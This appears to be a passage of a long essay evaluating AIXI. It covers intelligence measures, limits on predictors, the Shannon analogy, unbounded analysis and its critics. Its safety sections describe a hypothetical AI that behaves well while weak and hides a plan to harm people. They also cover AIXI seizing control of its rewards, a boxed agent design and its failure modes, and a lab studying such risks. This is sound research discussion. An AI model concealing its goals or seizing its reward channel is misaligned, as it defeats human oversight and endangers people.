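| Tries right first, then keeps the better button | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.153 |
| Always presses left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The curious agent ranks first with the original weights, but AIXI ranks first on the full measure, as it does in Hutter's earlier ordering of agents.

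The last column shows the main weakness of the measure. The agents and environments haven't changed, but on a universal machine that makes Trap simple and Dud complicated, the timid agent beats the curious one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any computable agent, however foolish, some universal machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Kolmogorov complexity has a theorem that limits the effect of the choice of machine, but they knew of none for AIXI.

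Bill Hibbard had raised the problem seven years earlier in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), where he argued that the measure is biased unless one restricts which universal machines count. He also translated the measure from Turing machines to finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and proved a "No Free Lunch" result for this version. Such results show that no method does better than any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

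Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Shane Legg's Thesis*, quote the thesis's reply to the usual No Free Lunch argument. The theorem assumes that all environments count equally, but Legg's measure is designed to give simple ones much more weight. This reply is correct, but the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, so it can't defend the measure against Leike and Hutter's result.

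Goertzel made a more practical complaint on the AGI mailing list. He said that a general theory of what AGI is already existed, but that it was "just not very useful" until somebody picked particular goals and environments, such as getting good grades at online universities. Another member replied that nobody could define "getting good grades" objectively, because it takes an intelligent judge to decide what counts. AIXI's formula avoids this problem by making reward part of the environment, which leaves no goal to interpret. But anybody who wants to test a real system still has to write a program that recognises good grades.

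Hutter has applied a related measure in practice. According to the introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, in 2006 he launched a €50,000 prize for lossless compression of human knowledge. Contestants compress text from Wikipedia, and the smallest file wins. Compressing well requires predicting well, so Hutter described the contest as turning the slippery concept of intelligence into "hard file size numbers". The size of each entry, including the program that unpacks it, is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text. The contest can therefore rank programs without any dispute about intelligence. It can't show how much smaller the file could get, because nobody can compute the smallest possible size.

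### Limits on what a designer can attempt

This case has to depend on the theorems themselves. Legg's (2008) doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, which Hutter supervised, includes a study of the limits on computable agents.

One of its results limits how simple a general predictor can be. Call a predictor good up to $n$ bits if it eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$. Putnam's argument shows that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since a short program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. So a predictor that is good up to $n$ bits must have a complexity of about $n$ bits or more.

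Goertzel had described a similar limit more loosely on the AGI list in 2002, adapting mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan about theorems and formal systems: "You can't solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound AGI program."

The second result follows from the first and Chaitin's work. Proving that a particular predictor is good up to $n$ bits would also prove that its complexity is at least about $n$. Chaitin showed that any consistent formal system can prove such lower bounds only up to some fixed number of bits. Good predictors exist beyond that level, but the system cannot prove that any of them is good.

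These limits could save a designer from wasting effort on looking for a small, elegant program that can learn any computable pattern, or on waiting for a proof that a very general one works. But the limits are fairly loose. Even 8,000 bits, or a thousand characters, isn't much for a learning program. The sequence that defeats the predictor is also contrived, because it is built from the predictor's own answers. A system could fail on every such sequence and still predict everything its users care about. And the second result gives little reason to hope that mathematics will guide the design of powerful systems, since Legg's theorem shows that part of the necessary analysis can't be done.

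The heaven-and-hell example already shows that nobody can guarantee an acting agent good results in every computable environment. Hutter drew a practical lesson from AIXI's lack of built-in knowledge by imagining a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, which would have to learn vision, language and movement from nothing. Without a teacher to guide it at first, he wrote, it would run out of battery. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the robot would lack information. A designer can conclude that a better learning algorithm won't remove the need for a teacher or for built-in knowledge. That seems to me as useful as anything in Legg's two theorems, though experience with raising children or animals could have suggested it.

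### Learning and planning

Hutter describes universal learning and planning under uncertainty as AIXI's two key elements. They are separate in the formula, where the sum over programs does all the learning and the alternating maxima and sums do all the planning. Neither is feasible to compute, but a designer can look for a practical substitute for each one separately. Any method that predicts observations and rewards could replace the sum over programs, and any method of searching through possible futures could replace the maxima and sums. The best-known program built from AIXI has this structure, with one method for prediction and another for search.

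Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, combined a learned model of the environment with planning before AIXI did. Hutter's theory adds a case in which modeling and planning can be separated exactly. With unlimited computation, the planner can use every prediction, so nothing is lost by making the model as accurate as possible first and working on planning afterwards.

With limited computation, this stops being true. Suppose an agent plays a video game and has room for only one of two models. The first predicts the scenery perfectly but loses track of the ball, while the second blurs the scenery and follows the ball. The first model gets more pixels right, but the agent plays better with the second. Its designer has to choose a model based on what the planner needs, and AIXI's formula doesn't help with that choice.

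AIXI also explores only when its planning favors it, as in the buttons example, and theorists have found that it sometimes explores too little. Leike (2017) describes agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Tor Lattimore combined such an agent with a reward-seeking one to make BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal. This means that the gap between the reward it can expect from its current position and the most that any policy could expect from there, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

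Defenders of the theory hope for results like this, in which a proof exposed a defect in AIXI and theorists designed an agent without it. But nobody can run BayesExp either. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. If the agent is in Trap and presses the right button, no policy can earn anything afterwards, so the agent meets the standard because its prospects of zero are the best possible.

### Legg and Goertzel on the value of theory

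Goertzel dismissed AIXItl in 2002, but in another exchange on the AGI list he said he expected mathematical theory to teach people a lot about AGI. He was less optimistic than Legg about how much researchers could learn from it, and thought it would "only get really useful when it is evolving in unison with practical AGI work". He expected to understand AGI considerably better only by experimenting with actual systems.

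In 1993 Goertzel published a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, and followed it with a mathematical definition of complexity. He then moved on to a question he found more interesting, how to make an intelligent program with feasible resources. Looking back, he thought that definitions might help people avoid some conceptual pitfalls but wouldn't move them very far towards AGI. Hibbard reports, however, that Goertzel, in his keynote at the 2008 AGI conference, described theory as one useful direction for research.

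In a passage quoted in *Shane Legg's Thesis*, Legg wrote after a conference that AIXI and the intelligence measure had become "a major landmark in the area". So many speakers cited him and Hutter that by the last day they were using the two men's first names. Legg admitted that many attendees disagreed with the approach. This is evidence that the theory gave researchers something to argue about, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Goertzel over whether theory helps anyone build things before practice catches up, and the history of another field is a better test of that question.

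### Shannon's limit and turbo codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, a transmission rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Shannon proved this by choosing the code at random. The receiver would compare the noisy signal with every message the sender could have sent and pick the most likely one. For messages of 1,000 bits, this means $2^{1000}$ comparisons, so the method was impractical, like AIXItl.

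The theorem did give engineers a number. Take the standard model of random noise and a code that sends two symbols for each bit of data, so that the code must work at half a bit per symbol. Shannon's formula for the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+S)$$

where $S$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Setting $C$ to 1/2 gives $S = 1$. In the units engineers use for the energy spent on each bit of data, this is 0 decibels (dB), and no code of this kind can work reliably with less.

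Without any code, a sender needs about 9.6 dB to get the error rate down to one bit in 100,000. Decibels are logarithmic, so this is about nine times the energy at the limit. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes, which reached the same error rate at 0.7 dB, or about 17 per cent above the limit. (They used two-valued signals, for which the limit is closer to 0.2 dB, so the real gap was about half a decibel.)

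Their transmitter applied one simple code to the data and another to a shuffled copy. The receiver had a decoder for each code, and the decoders exchanged and improved their estimates over 18 rounds. The shuffling made the whole code somewhat like the random codes in Shannon's proof, while each half stayed easy to decode.

The theorem helped engineers in the ways Hutter hopes AIXI can. They knew how much improvement was available, could score any code by its distance from the limit, and had no reason to try to beat that limit. But the theorem gave them no practical decoder, and they waited 45 years for one that came so close. Berrou later described the invention as the result of patient experiments with existing parts. Theory had even discouraged some people, because many engineers treated a different figure, the "cutoff rate", as the practical limit for decoding. For codes like this one,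 the cutoff rate is about 2.5 dB, and turbo codes went well past it. On the whole, this history fits Goertzel's view of theory better than Legg's.

Shannon's limit is also a generous precedent for AIXI, because engineers could compute it from measurements of the channel. Nobody can compute AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure, so a designer can't find out how far a program falls short of it. The score also depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas engineers who measure the same noise will agree on the channel's capacity.

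Another difference, at least as important, is that engineers choose the code and so could look for one that was easy to decode, while AI designers don't choose the world their agent has to understand. They can pick easier tasks, but then they give up the generality that made AIXI interesting.

A closer parallel comes from data analysis. Hutter quotes an anonymous reviewer of his 2000 paper, who wrote that this line of theory had already led to two practical methods, minimum description length (MDL) and minimum message length (MML), and that AIXI might do something similar for decision theory and reinforcement learning. Both methods choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. Suppose a straight line takes 20 bits to specify and its errors on some measurements take 300, while a wiggly curve takes 100 bits and its errors take 260. The methods would choose the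 line, because its total is 320 bits and the curve's is 360. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the user chooses a limited way of writing down hypotheses and measures their lengths in that form.

The reviewer's history is half right. Jorma Rissanen developed minimum description length (MDL) in the 1970s with Kolmogorov's idea in mind, but Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published minimum message length (MML) in 1968, working from Shannon's information theory. MDL still shows that an uncomputable definition can lead to a useful method if we give up universality.

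A sceptic in *Shane Legg's Thesis* offered a less flattering comparison with STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems. Researchers could express a huge variety of problems in it, and they had a theorem that the A* search algorithm would find the best plan if its estimates of the distance to the goal were good and never too high. The sceptic said that general intelligence was then "just" a matter of finding good estimates, and that with AIXI it had become "just" a matter of estimating Kolmogorov complexity. Planning researchers later found ways to generate useful estimates automatically, for example by solving an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes the effects of another. This made their planners much faster but did not make them generally intelligent.

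## The case for using AIXI to find flaws in safety ideas

Researchers can use AIXI to check whether a plan for safe AI would work, without building or approximating AIXI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in 2003 on the mailing list where Goertzel had dismissed AIXItl the year before. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and feared that a badly designed superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. He thought most ideas for preventing this were too vague to refute. Hutter had written down everything that determines AIXI's behavior, so if a safety idea fails when applied to AIXI, the person who proposed it can't rescue it by adding a feature.

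### An acid test for intuitions

Yudkowsky tried to explain to Bill Hibbard why training by reward and punishment alone wouldn't make an AI safe. By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard answered that he was forgetting about temporal credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Anyone with an unfinished design can answer this way, by appealing to features the system might have later. Yudkowsky said that a formalism like AIXI provides "an acid test of your intuitions" because it rules out such answers. Hibbard's answer would not work for AIXI, which already assigns credit perfectly by calculating the total reward that follows from each action.

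Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing three years later. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a "different algorithm" that somehow avoided the problem. Hibbard (2006), replying to two of Yudkowsky's draft papers, said that Yudkowsky hadn't shown a general problem and was relying on specific examples such as primitive neural networks. AIXI is a good test case for both men because it is completely defined and is not primitive.

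Yudkowsky worried most about failures that a programmer wouldn't notice. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality comes from rational self-interest, and that an AI's intelligence can grow only slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its interest. While the AI is weak and depends on its programmer, cooperation does benefit it, so it behaves well and the programmer's theory seems correct. Once the AI is much more intelligent than people, it works out that it would gain more by turning them into computing hardware, and that it should hide this plan until it is ready.

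Goertzel thought AI builders might need a systematic theory of AI morality, but he expected to find out by experimenting. Yudkowsky answered that without a theory you can't tell whether you need one, because experiments like the selfish AI look fine until it's too late. He proposed practicing on AIXI. He asked whether Goertzel would admit that he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI if shown that his plan would wipe out humanity when carried out on AIXI, and that he hadn't noticed.

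Goertzel replied that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI and was typing at about 90 words a minute between more urgent jobs. He said that the things he missed in a few spare moments showed little about what his team would miss in Novamente, the system they were building and understood much better.

AIXI can refute a general claim, such as that rewarding any learning agent for good behavior will make it good, because a general claim needs only one counterexample and the counterexample doesn't have to be buildable. But a plan that relies on particular features of Novamente could still work, though its designer would have to name the feature that makes the difference. Yudkowsky went further and said that anyone who can't spot the deadly structure in AIXI doesn't know how to make Novamente safe. That doesn't follow, because an engineer could know Novamente well without having studied AIXI.

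Yudkowsky doubted that the test would change many minds, since people could still say "my system wouldn't do that". He didn't publish a full critique of AIXI. One forum critic later complained that Yudkowsky had had nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI would turn on people, and said he would have changed his mind immediately if shown such a proof. Other researchers eventually proved theorems about how agents like AIXI treat their rewards.

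### The challenge to AIXItl

Yudkowsky used the same method to attack the claim that AIXItl is intelligent. He said there were problems that people could easily solve for the maximum reward but that AIXI, as far as he could tell, couldn't solve even in principle. Goertzel didn't believe it. Yudkowsky promised an example that was intuitively fair, physically possible and similar to important real situations. Success in it would be measured only by reward and would require reasoning that AIXItl can't do.

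Shane Legg guessed that the example would involve Gödel's theorem. An examiner could show AIXItl a series of mathematical statements, some of them true but unprovable in a standard system of axioms, and reward it for correctly saying which were true. Yudkowsky rejected this because he thought AIXItl would learn whatever rule the examiner was using after a few punishments for wrong answers. He expected it to do far better than people. So he also used AIXItl's definition to defend it.

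His own challenge was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With some invented rewards, your result is:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 0.2 |

You get more by defecting whatever the copy does, so the standard advice in game theory is to defect. If both players defect, each gets 0.2. But two exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so either both get 0.6 or both get 0.2. Someone who sees this will cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

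Yudkowsky based his version on what he called the Golden Law. In a message on the status of superrationality, Yudkowsky (2003) explained that sufficiently similar decision processes give correlated outputs even when they are far apart, so an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of every copy of its decision process. He said he saw at once from AIXI's definition that it couldn't handle such correlations.

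AIXItl has trouble predicting a copy of itself, partly because it runs far longer than any of the programs it considers. None of those programs can run a second AIXItl to find out what it will do. The LessWrong discussion *the problem with aixi* similarly explains that the whole agent isn't in its own hypothesis space. A human mind copied onto a computer could be short and fast enough to be among the programs AIXItl considers, so it might be able to predict a person but not a copy of itself.

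More time wouldn't solve the problem, because AIXI's formula compares actions while holding each candidate environment fixed. If one candidate correctly describes the other player as a machine running the same program on the same inputs, the machine's move in that environment doesn't depend on which action AIXI is considering. Defecting therefore always looks better, by 0.2 or 0.4, so an accurate model of its opponent would lead the agent to defect.

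AIXItl could still end up cooperating with a copy of itself for the wrong reason. Suppose it gives equal weight to three kinds of opponent: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one ("Mirror") that always makes the same move as AIXItl. In a single game, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.4 and defecting about 0.47, so AIXItl defects, and its copy does the same. If they play again, AIXItl can rule out the opponent that always cooperates, and the other two are equally likely. Cooperating now has an expected reward of 0.3 and defecting 0.2, even if this is the last game. Both agents cooperate, which leaves Mirror as the only remaining hypothesis, so they keep cooperating. Mirror predicts every result correctly, but it is false because neither machine reads the other's move.

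The challenge is strongest for a single game. In a repeated game, the result depends on how much weight AIXI gives to false but useful hypotheses. Yudkowsky said that many other problems would defeat AIXI for the same reason but would be much harder to describe.

### Is the challenge fair?

Wei Dai, another member of the list, pointed out that game theorists didn't generally accept superrationality as a principle of rational choice. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's own decision rule already led to it. That rule judged an action by the average value of the possible states of the world, weighted by how probable each would be if you chose that action. Your cooperation makes your copy's cooperation much more probable, so the rule favors cooperating.

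Hal Finney raised the same objection on another list and compared the game to Newcomb's paradox, in which a reliable predictor has already put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a small prize. Taking both boxes always adds the small prize, but people who take both usually miss the large one. Finney said that most game theorists would call cooperation irrational even though it leads to a better result. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the consensus but said it was wrong.

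His rule that only reward would count helped him here. If two people who cooperate get 0.6 each and two AIXItls get 0.2 each, the people have won, whatever game theorists call their reasoning. Hutter's theorems compare agents in the same environment, but in this challenge each player faces a copy of itself, so the person and AIXItl are in different environments. The result is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it shows that they don't cover environments that contain copies of the agent, which could matter a lot for software that anyone can duplicate.

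A later forum commenter accused Yudkowsky of judging minds by a hand-picked set of games, since for every game that rewards some feature of a decision-maker, another punishes it. Someone else replied that the prisoner's dilemma is not an obscure choice. That reply is reasonable, but a game against an exact copy of oneself is much rarer than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The discussion *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* proposes a different game, without copies. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string and presses one of two buttons. One button pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. Either way, the player then sees a 256-bit string that produces the first string when fed into SHA-512, a standard function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. A person would soon ignore the strings and press the button that pays.

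AIXItl can't ignore them so easily, because its ratings depend on programs that account for the whole history. The programs with the most weight store the short string and calculate the long one from it. To find such a program before pressing a button, AIXItl would have to reverse SHA-512. Programs that store the long string need 256 more bits, so they have about one part in $2^{256}$ of the weight. A candidate that uses only these programs can prove almost nothing about its expected reward. AIXI avoids this problem because it has unlimited computing power, so the game tests only Hutter's attempt to make AIXI computable.

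### Poe, Shannon and unbounded analysis

Yudkowsky later gave a more general defense of studying programs that nobody can run. He called the method unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do with unlimited computing power. His main example is chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, Poe also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and he reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But in chess, he said, "no one move" follows necessarily from another, and nobody can tell from the present position what the position will be later. Poe thought this argument amounted to a mathematical proof.

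In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would search every legal line of play to the end and choose a move that leads to the best result it can force. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ possible games, so no computer could finish the search. But he had answered Poe by showing that a machine doesn't need each move to follow from the last if it can consider all of them.

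IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from the 47 years in between. Knowing how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power may still leave you decades from a practical solution. But if you couldn't solve it even with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it with less, and you are probably confused about what the problem is.

One of several new ideas programmers needed in those years was alpha-beta pruning, which skips a line of play once the program knows that one of the players has a better option elsewhere. If each position has 35 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining about 1.8 billion positions. With pruning and the best possible ordering of moves, about 86,000 are enough. Shannon's definition of the full search let programmers prove that the program still chooses a move of the same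 value.

Yudkowsky also describes a programmer who talks about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and gives it a Greek letter, which makes the idea look rigorous. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, gets stuck on the part that calculates the goodness, and only then realizes that the Greek letter had no definition. Yudkowsky thinks people can discover this kind of gap sooner by asking at a whiteboard whether they could write the program for an impossibly large computer.

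He gives two further reasons to work this way on questions about advanced AI. Present-day programs may not be able to show the behavior in question, and very capable systems may have fewer quirks. Early chess programs made strange moves that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones mostly make good moves. If AI agents change in the same way, a theory of ideal agents should describe later systems better than earlier ones.

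Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", after the frictionless objects in physics textbooks, and says that people must be able to picture it before they can understand more complicated cases. He regards its publication as a watershed for AI safety because, when someone pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own rewards, nobody could answer "Oh, I didn't mean that".

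### How unbounded analysis goes wrong

The risk is that theorists may never discover their mistakes, because nobody can run AIXI and see the wrong answer or crash that usually reveals a mistake in a program.

A theorist may also simplify away the hard part of the problem. Yudkowsky's example is an AI trying to build a more capable successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But the first AI would then have to be larger than the second, so this doesn't show how an AI could safely build something more intelligent than itself.

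Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn the failure into a new requirement. Here, the first AI must approve the successor from general facts about its design, without predicting its exact actions. He and his colleagues then studied agents that search for logical proofs about their successors. No real computer could finish the search in time, but approving a successor remained hard even with unlimited computing power, so they had reason to think they hadn't simplified the problem away. They worked on it for about nine years, only on paper.

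Another mistake is to hide the unsolved part of a problem in an extra term. Under AIXI's formula, nothing in the world can damage the agent's own computer. Someone who notices this might write that the agent maximises its expected reward *plus* a term for the effects of its actions on its hardware. If nobody can say how to calculate that term, even with unlimited computing power, the new formula names the problem without solving it. Yudkowsky says a paper that was very easy to write is one warning sign of either mistake.

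By this standard, AIXI is a poor model for some questions. As the RSA example showed, codebreaking is trivial for AIXI once it knows the rule, so anyone who uses it to study computer security has left out the problem they meant to study. AIXI is better suited to asking what an agent would do if it were extremely good at getting reward, because more computing power makes that question easier to answer without changing it. Anyone using the method must therefore judge each time which part of the problem is hard, and Yudkowsky gives warning signs but no rule for deciding this.

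### The objection that Shannon had a program

A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's dialogues argued that Solomonoff induction is much less like Shannon's chess machine than Yudkowsky suggests. Shannon's full search is finite, and his paper also describes a feasible program that would look only a few moves ahead. Even a machine made of gears could have played bad chess this way, and beating a few beginners would have been enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, needs infinite computation, and the obvious finite versions either consider too few programs to be useful or need more computing power than the universe could provide.

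The commenter divided progress on a problem into stages:

1. having no idea how to solve it
2. solving it with infinite computation
3. solving it with a finite but unimaginably large amount
4. solving it with a computer the size of the universe
5. solving it with a computer a few orders of magnitude better than ours
6. solving it with a real one

Each step might need an equally large advance in understanding. Solomonoff took us from the first stage to the second, while Shannon took us from the first to the third and, for mediocre chess play, almost to the last.

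Someone replied that the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences is a useful, abridged version of Solomonoff induction. If you look up 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, you get a list of known rules that produce those numbers. But this works because mathematicians have spent decades choosing the rules, so it gives little support to the idea that the search itself is practical.

Another commenter doubted that practical solutions usually resemble the ones that assume unlimited computing power, as they do in chess. For example, you can sort a list by trying every possible order. For 20 items, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, while a good sorting method works differently and needs fewer than 100 comparisons. The reply was that even this wasteful method is a big improvement on not knowing what sorting is. That is true, but it supports only a modest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which an unlimited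 solution shows that we know what we are asking for but may not help us find a practical way to get it.

Researchers who use unbounded analysis have partly accepted the objection. In a forum exchange, one of them said that the idealised steps should be limits of ordinary algorithms, as Solomonoff induction is. A critic replied with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's warning that paradoxes often come from taking a limit too early. On this view, theorists should start with an agent with limited computing power and let that power grow only at the end.

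Neural networks are also a problem for the claim that confusion has to be resolved first. Engineers have trained programs to do many things that nobody could specify in advance, even for a computer with unlimited power, so people can build a system while still confused about how it does its job. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing as advice about safety, because people who are confused about how a system works may not know what they have built.

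The objection that AIXI cannot be run is less damaging when AIXI is used as a source of counterexamples, because a counterexample doesn't have to run. But it does matter when someone wants to conclude that a real system has the same flaw. Shannon's feasible chess program was a simplified version of his perfect one, so people could see what the two had in common. Anyone who argues that a trained AI system shares a flaw with AIXI has to show separately how the two are connected.

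### AIXI Labs

Some researchers now use AIXI to design safer agents as well as to criticise unsafe ones. Michael Cohen and colleagues defined a variant that seeks reward only within a short episode, while its human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent gains nothing from influencing the outside world. They proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would and that, given a further assumption, it doesn't learn to seek power outside the room.

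*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* specifies its agent completely, so readers could look for precise mistakes. Cohen offered cash for them and listed the payments in the paper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, earned $90 for pointing out consequences of how the agent measures simplicity, and another $35 for suggesting that simulated aliens inside one of the agent's simple models of the world might convert it into a fast approximation. These objections are strange, but they concern specific parts of a fully specified agent, as Yudkowsky had wanted in the 2003 debate.

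Hutter has also spoken on the subject. His publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a November 2024 talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

In July 2026 researchers announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation built around the theory. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. AIXI Labs plans to study risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI, apply the most promising results to agents based on language models, and test whether the theory's predictions hold for those agents.

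If making superintelligence safe is very hard, and researchers can show this scientifically, the group thinks theorems backed by surprising experimental results could persuade leading scientists sooner and strengthen the case for a pause. If it is fairly easy and there is enough time, the group hopes to develop safety measures that AI companies will adopt. Much of this work extends Cohen's research on cautious variants of AIXI. The group also plans to attack its own safety measures, which could reveal more sophisticated failures than it would otherwise find.

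AIXI Labs chose AIXI partly because textbook reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which rules out environments like Trap in the earlier buttons example. An agent can't learn to avoid a fatal mistake by making it, so it has to generalise correctly from other experience. The group thinks the main problem in AI safety has this form. People need to teach an agent to act for them with some independence, and the agent must not interfere with the teaching. AIXI's environments include traps, so researchers can at least use AIXI to state the problem.

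The group would prefer to study efficient algorithms that are proven to work in such environments, but none exist. Modern AI succeeds by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they doubt that anyone can build a theory of safety directly on efficient algorithms without replacing deep learning.

The group also believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term rewards become more like some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. A skeptic would most want to see this claim established, and the group says it needs a more rigorous argument. Its open questions include how limits on computation change an agent's preference for simple explanations, and how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves. Cole Wyeth, one of the group's researchers, provisionally takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model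 rich enough to contain the problems of making superintelligence safe. This stance doesn't depend on how those questions are answered.

The modest stance justifies using AIXI to find problems and refute general claims, but it doesn't support the group's further hope that conclusions tested on today's agents will also hold for much more powerful ones. An experiment on a language model can confirm a prediction for that model, but extending that prediction to a superintelligence requires some reason to think that AIXI describes both. The group planned to focus more on experiments starting with its next round of research fellowships, and said it would publish results that contradicted its expectations.

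## The case that AIXI idealises the wrong agent

Some critics of AIXI agree with Hutter that a science of intelligence needs formal ideals, but think his theory leaves out the main thing it should explain, like a theory of braking that leaves out friction. AIXI has unlimited computing power and sits outside the world it acts on. Real agents have neither advantage, and these critics think that coping without them is a large part of intelligence.

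### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argued that AI researchers had chosen the wrong ideal. Theorists usually started from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value given what the agent has observed. AIXI is perfectly rational in this sense, with Solomonoff's weights as its probabilities. But real agents need time to work out the best action, and the world changes while they think. An exhaustive chess search, for example, may take $10^{50}$ times too long to find the right move.

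They proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, on which the best agent is the best program that a given machine can run in time:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected value of what happens when $M$ runs the program $l$. Perfect rationality maximises over every rule for choosing actions, including rules that no program on $M$ could follow in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can store an enormous but finite number of programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score against chess grandmasters under tournament rules.

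One of their examples is a machine that reads the address on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose one program takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5 per letter on average, while a more careful one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. Either program earns nothing if it runs out of time.

| Time until the next letter | Fast program | Careful program |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 |
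| Always 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 seconds, all equally likely | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The careful program reasons better but loses in two of the three cases. In the last one, it finishes only 30 per cent of the letters, while the fast program finishes half. Hutter's framework can't represent this difference, because the environment does nothing until the agent has chosen its action. AIXItl limits the running time of the programs it tests, but the environment still does nothing until AIXItl has tested them all.

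Russell and Subramanian suspected but did not prove that programs designed to be right eventually are a poor starting point for finding the best program a machine can run. If so, Hutter's top-down method starts in the wrong place.

Their own standard also leaves most of the work to the designer. It defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it. They could construct one only for simple machines that run a few ready-made decision procedures, and they had not identified the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer. The designer also has to supply the probabilities of the environments, whereas Hutter's theory provides them. One can combine the two ideas by using Solomonoff's weights for $\mathbf{E}$. The best agent is then the program with the highest Legg-Hutter score among those the machine can run in time, but nobody could compute the scores, and they would still depend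 on the choice of universal machine.

Nearly thirty years later, Orton's *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (2023) started from the same complaint, that theories of optimal decisions often define solutions nobody can compute, and contributed three new models. Researchers evidently hadn't agreed on a theory of limited agents that could replace AIXI.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

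Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under this definition, an intelligent system must manage limited memory and processing speed. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. It must also be open to tasks it has no procedure for and to evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

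No strategy can be optimal under these conditions, because the system has to ignore some possibilities it knows are relevant. It can only make the best use of its experience that its resources allow.

Unlimited computing power removes this problem instead of solving it. In Wang's terms, a system has sufficient knowledge if it has a procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough computing power to run that procedure. AIXI may start with no knowledge of its environment, but its formula is a procedure for every problem it can meet, and it always has the computing power to run it. Wang therefore considers AIXI more like an ordinary sorting program than a mind.

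Legg and Hutter had already rejected definitions of this kind. In a passage that Wang quotes in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, they call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They also argue that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

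The rat is a good argument against rating a system as more intelligent because it is efficient, but Wang doesn't do this. He calls resources insufficient relative to the tasks a system faces, so a vastly more powerful computer could still be intelligent if some of its tasks were too hard for it to solve perfectly. His definition excludes only machines for which no task is too hard, such as AIXI.

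Much of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "intelligence". Wang's more important claim for designers is that giving a system with limited resources more of them doesn't necessarily make it more like a system with unlimited resources. Some programs do converge to AIXI as they get more computing time. But a system built to forget, guess quickly and handle interruptions might just get better at doing those things. Whether AIXI describes powerful future systems therefore depends on how people build them.

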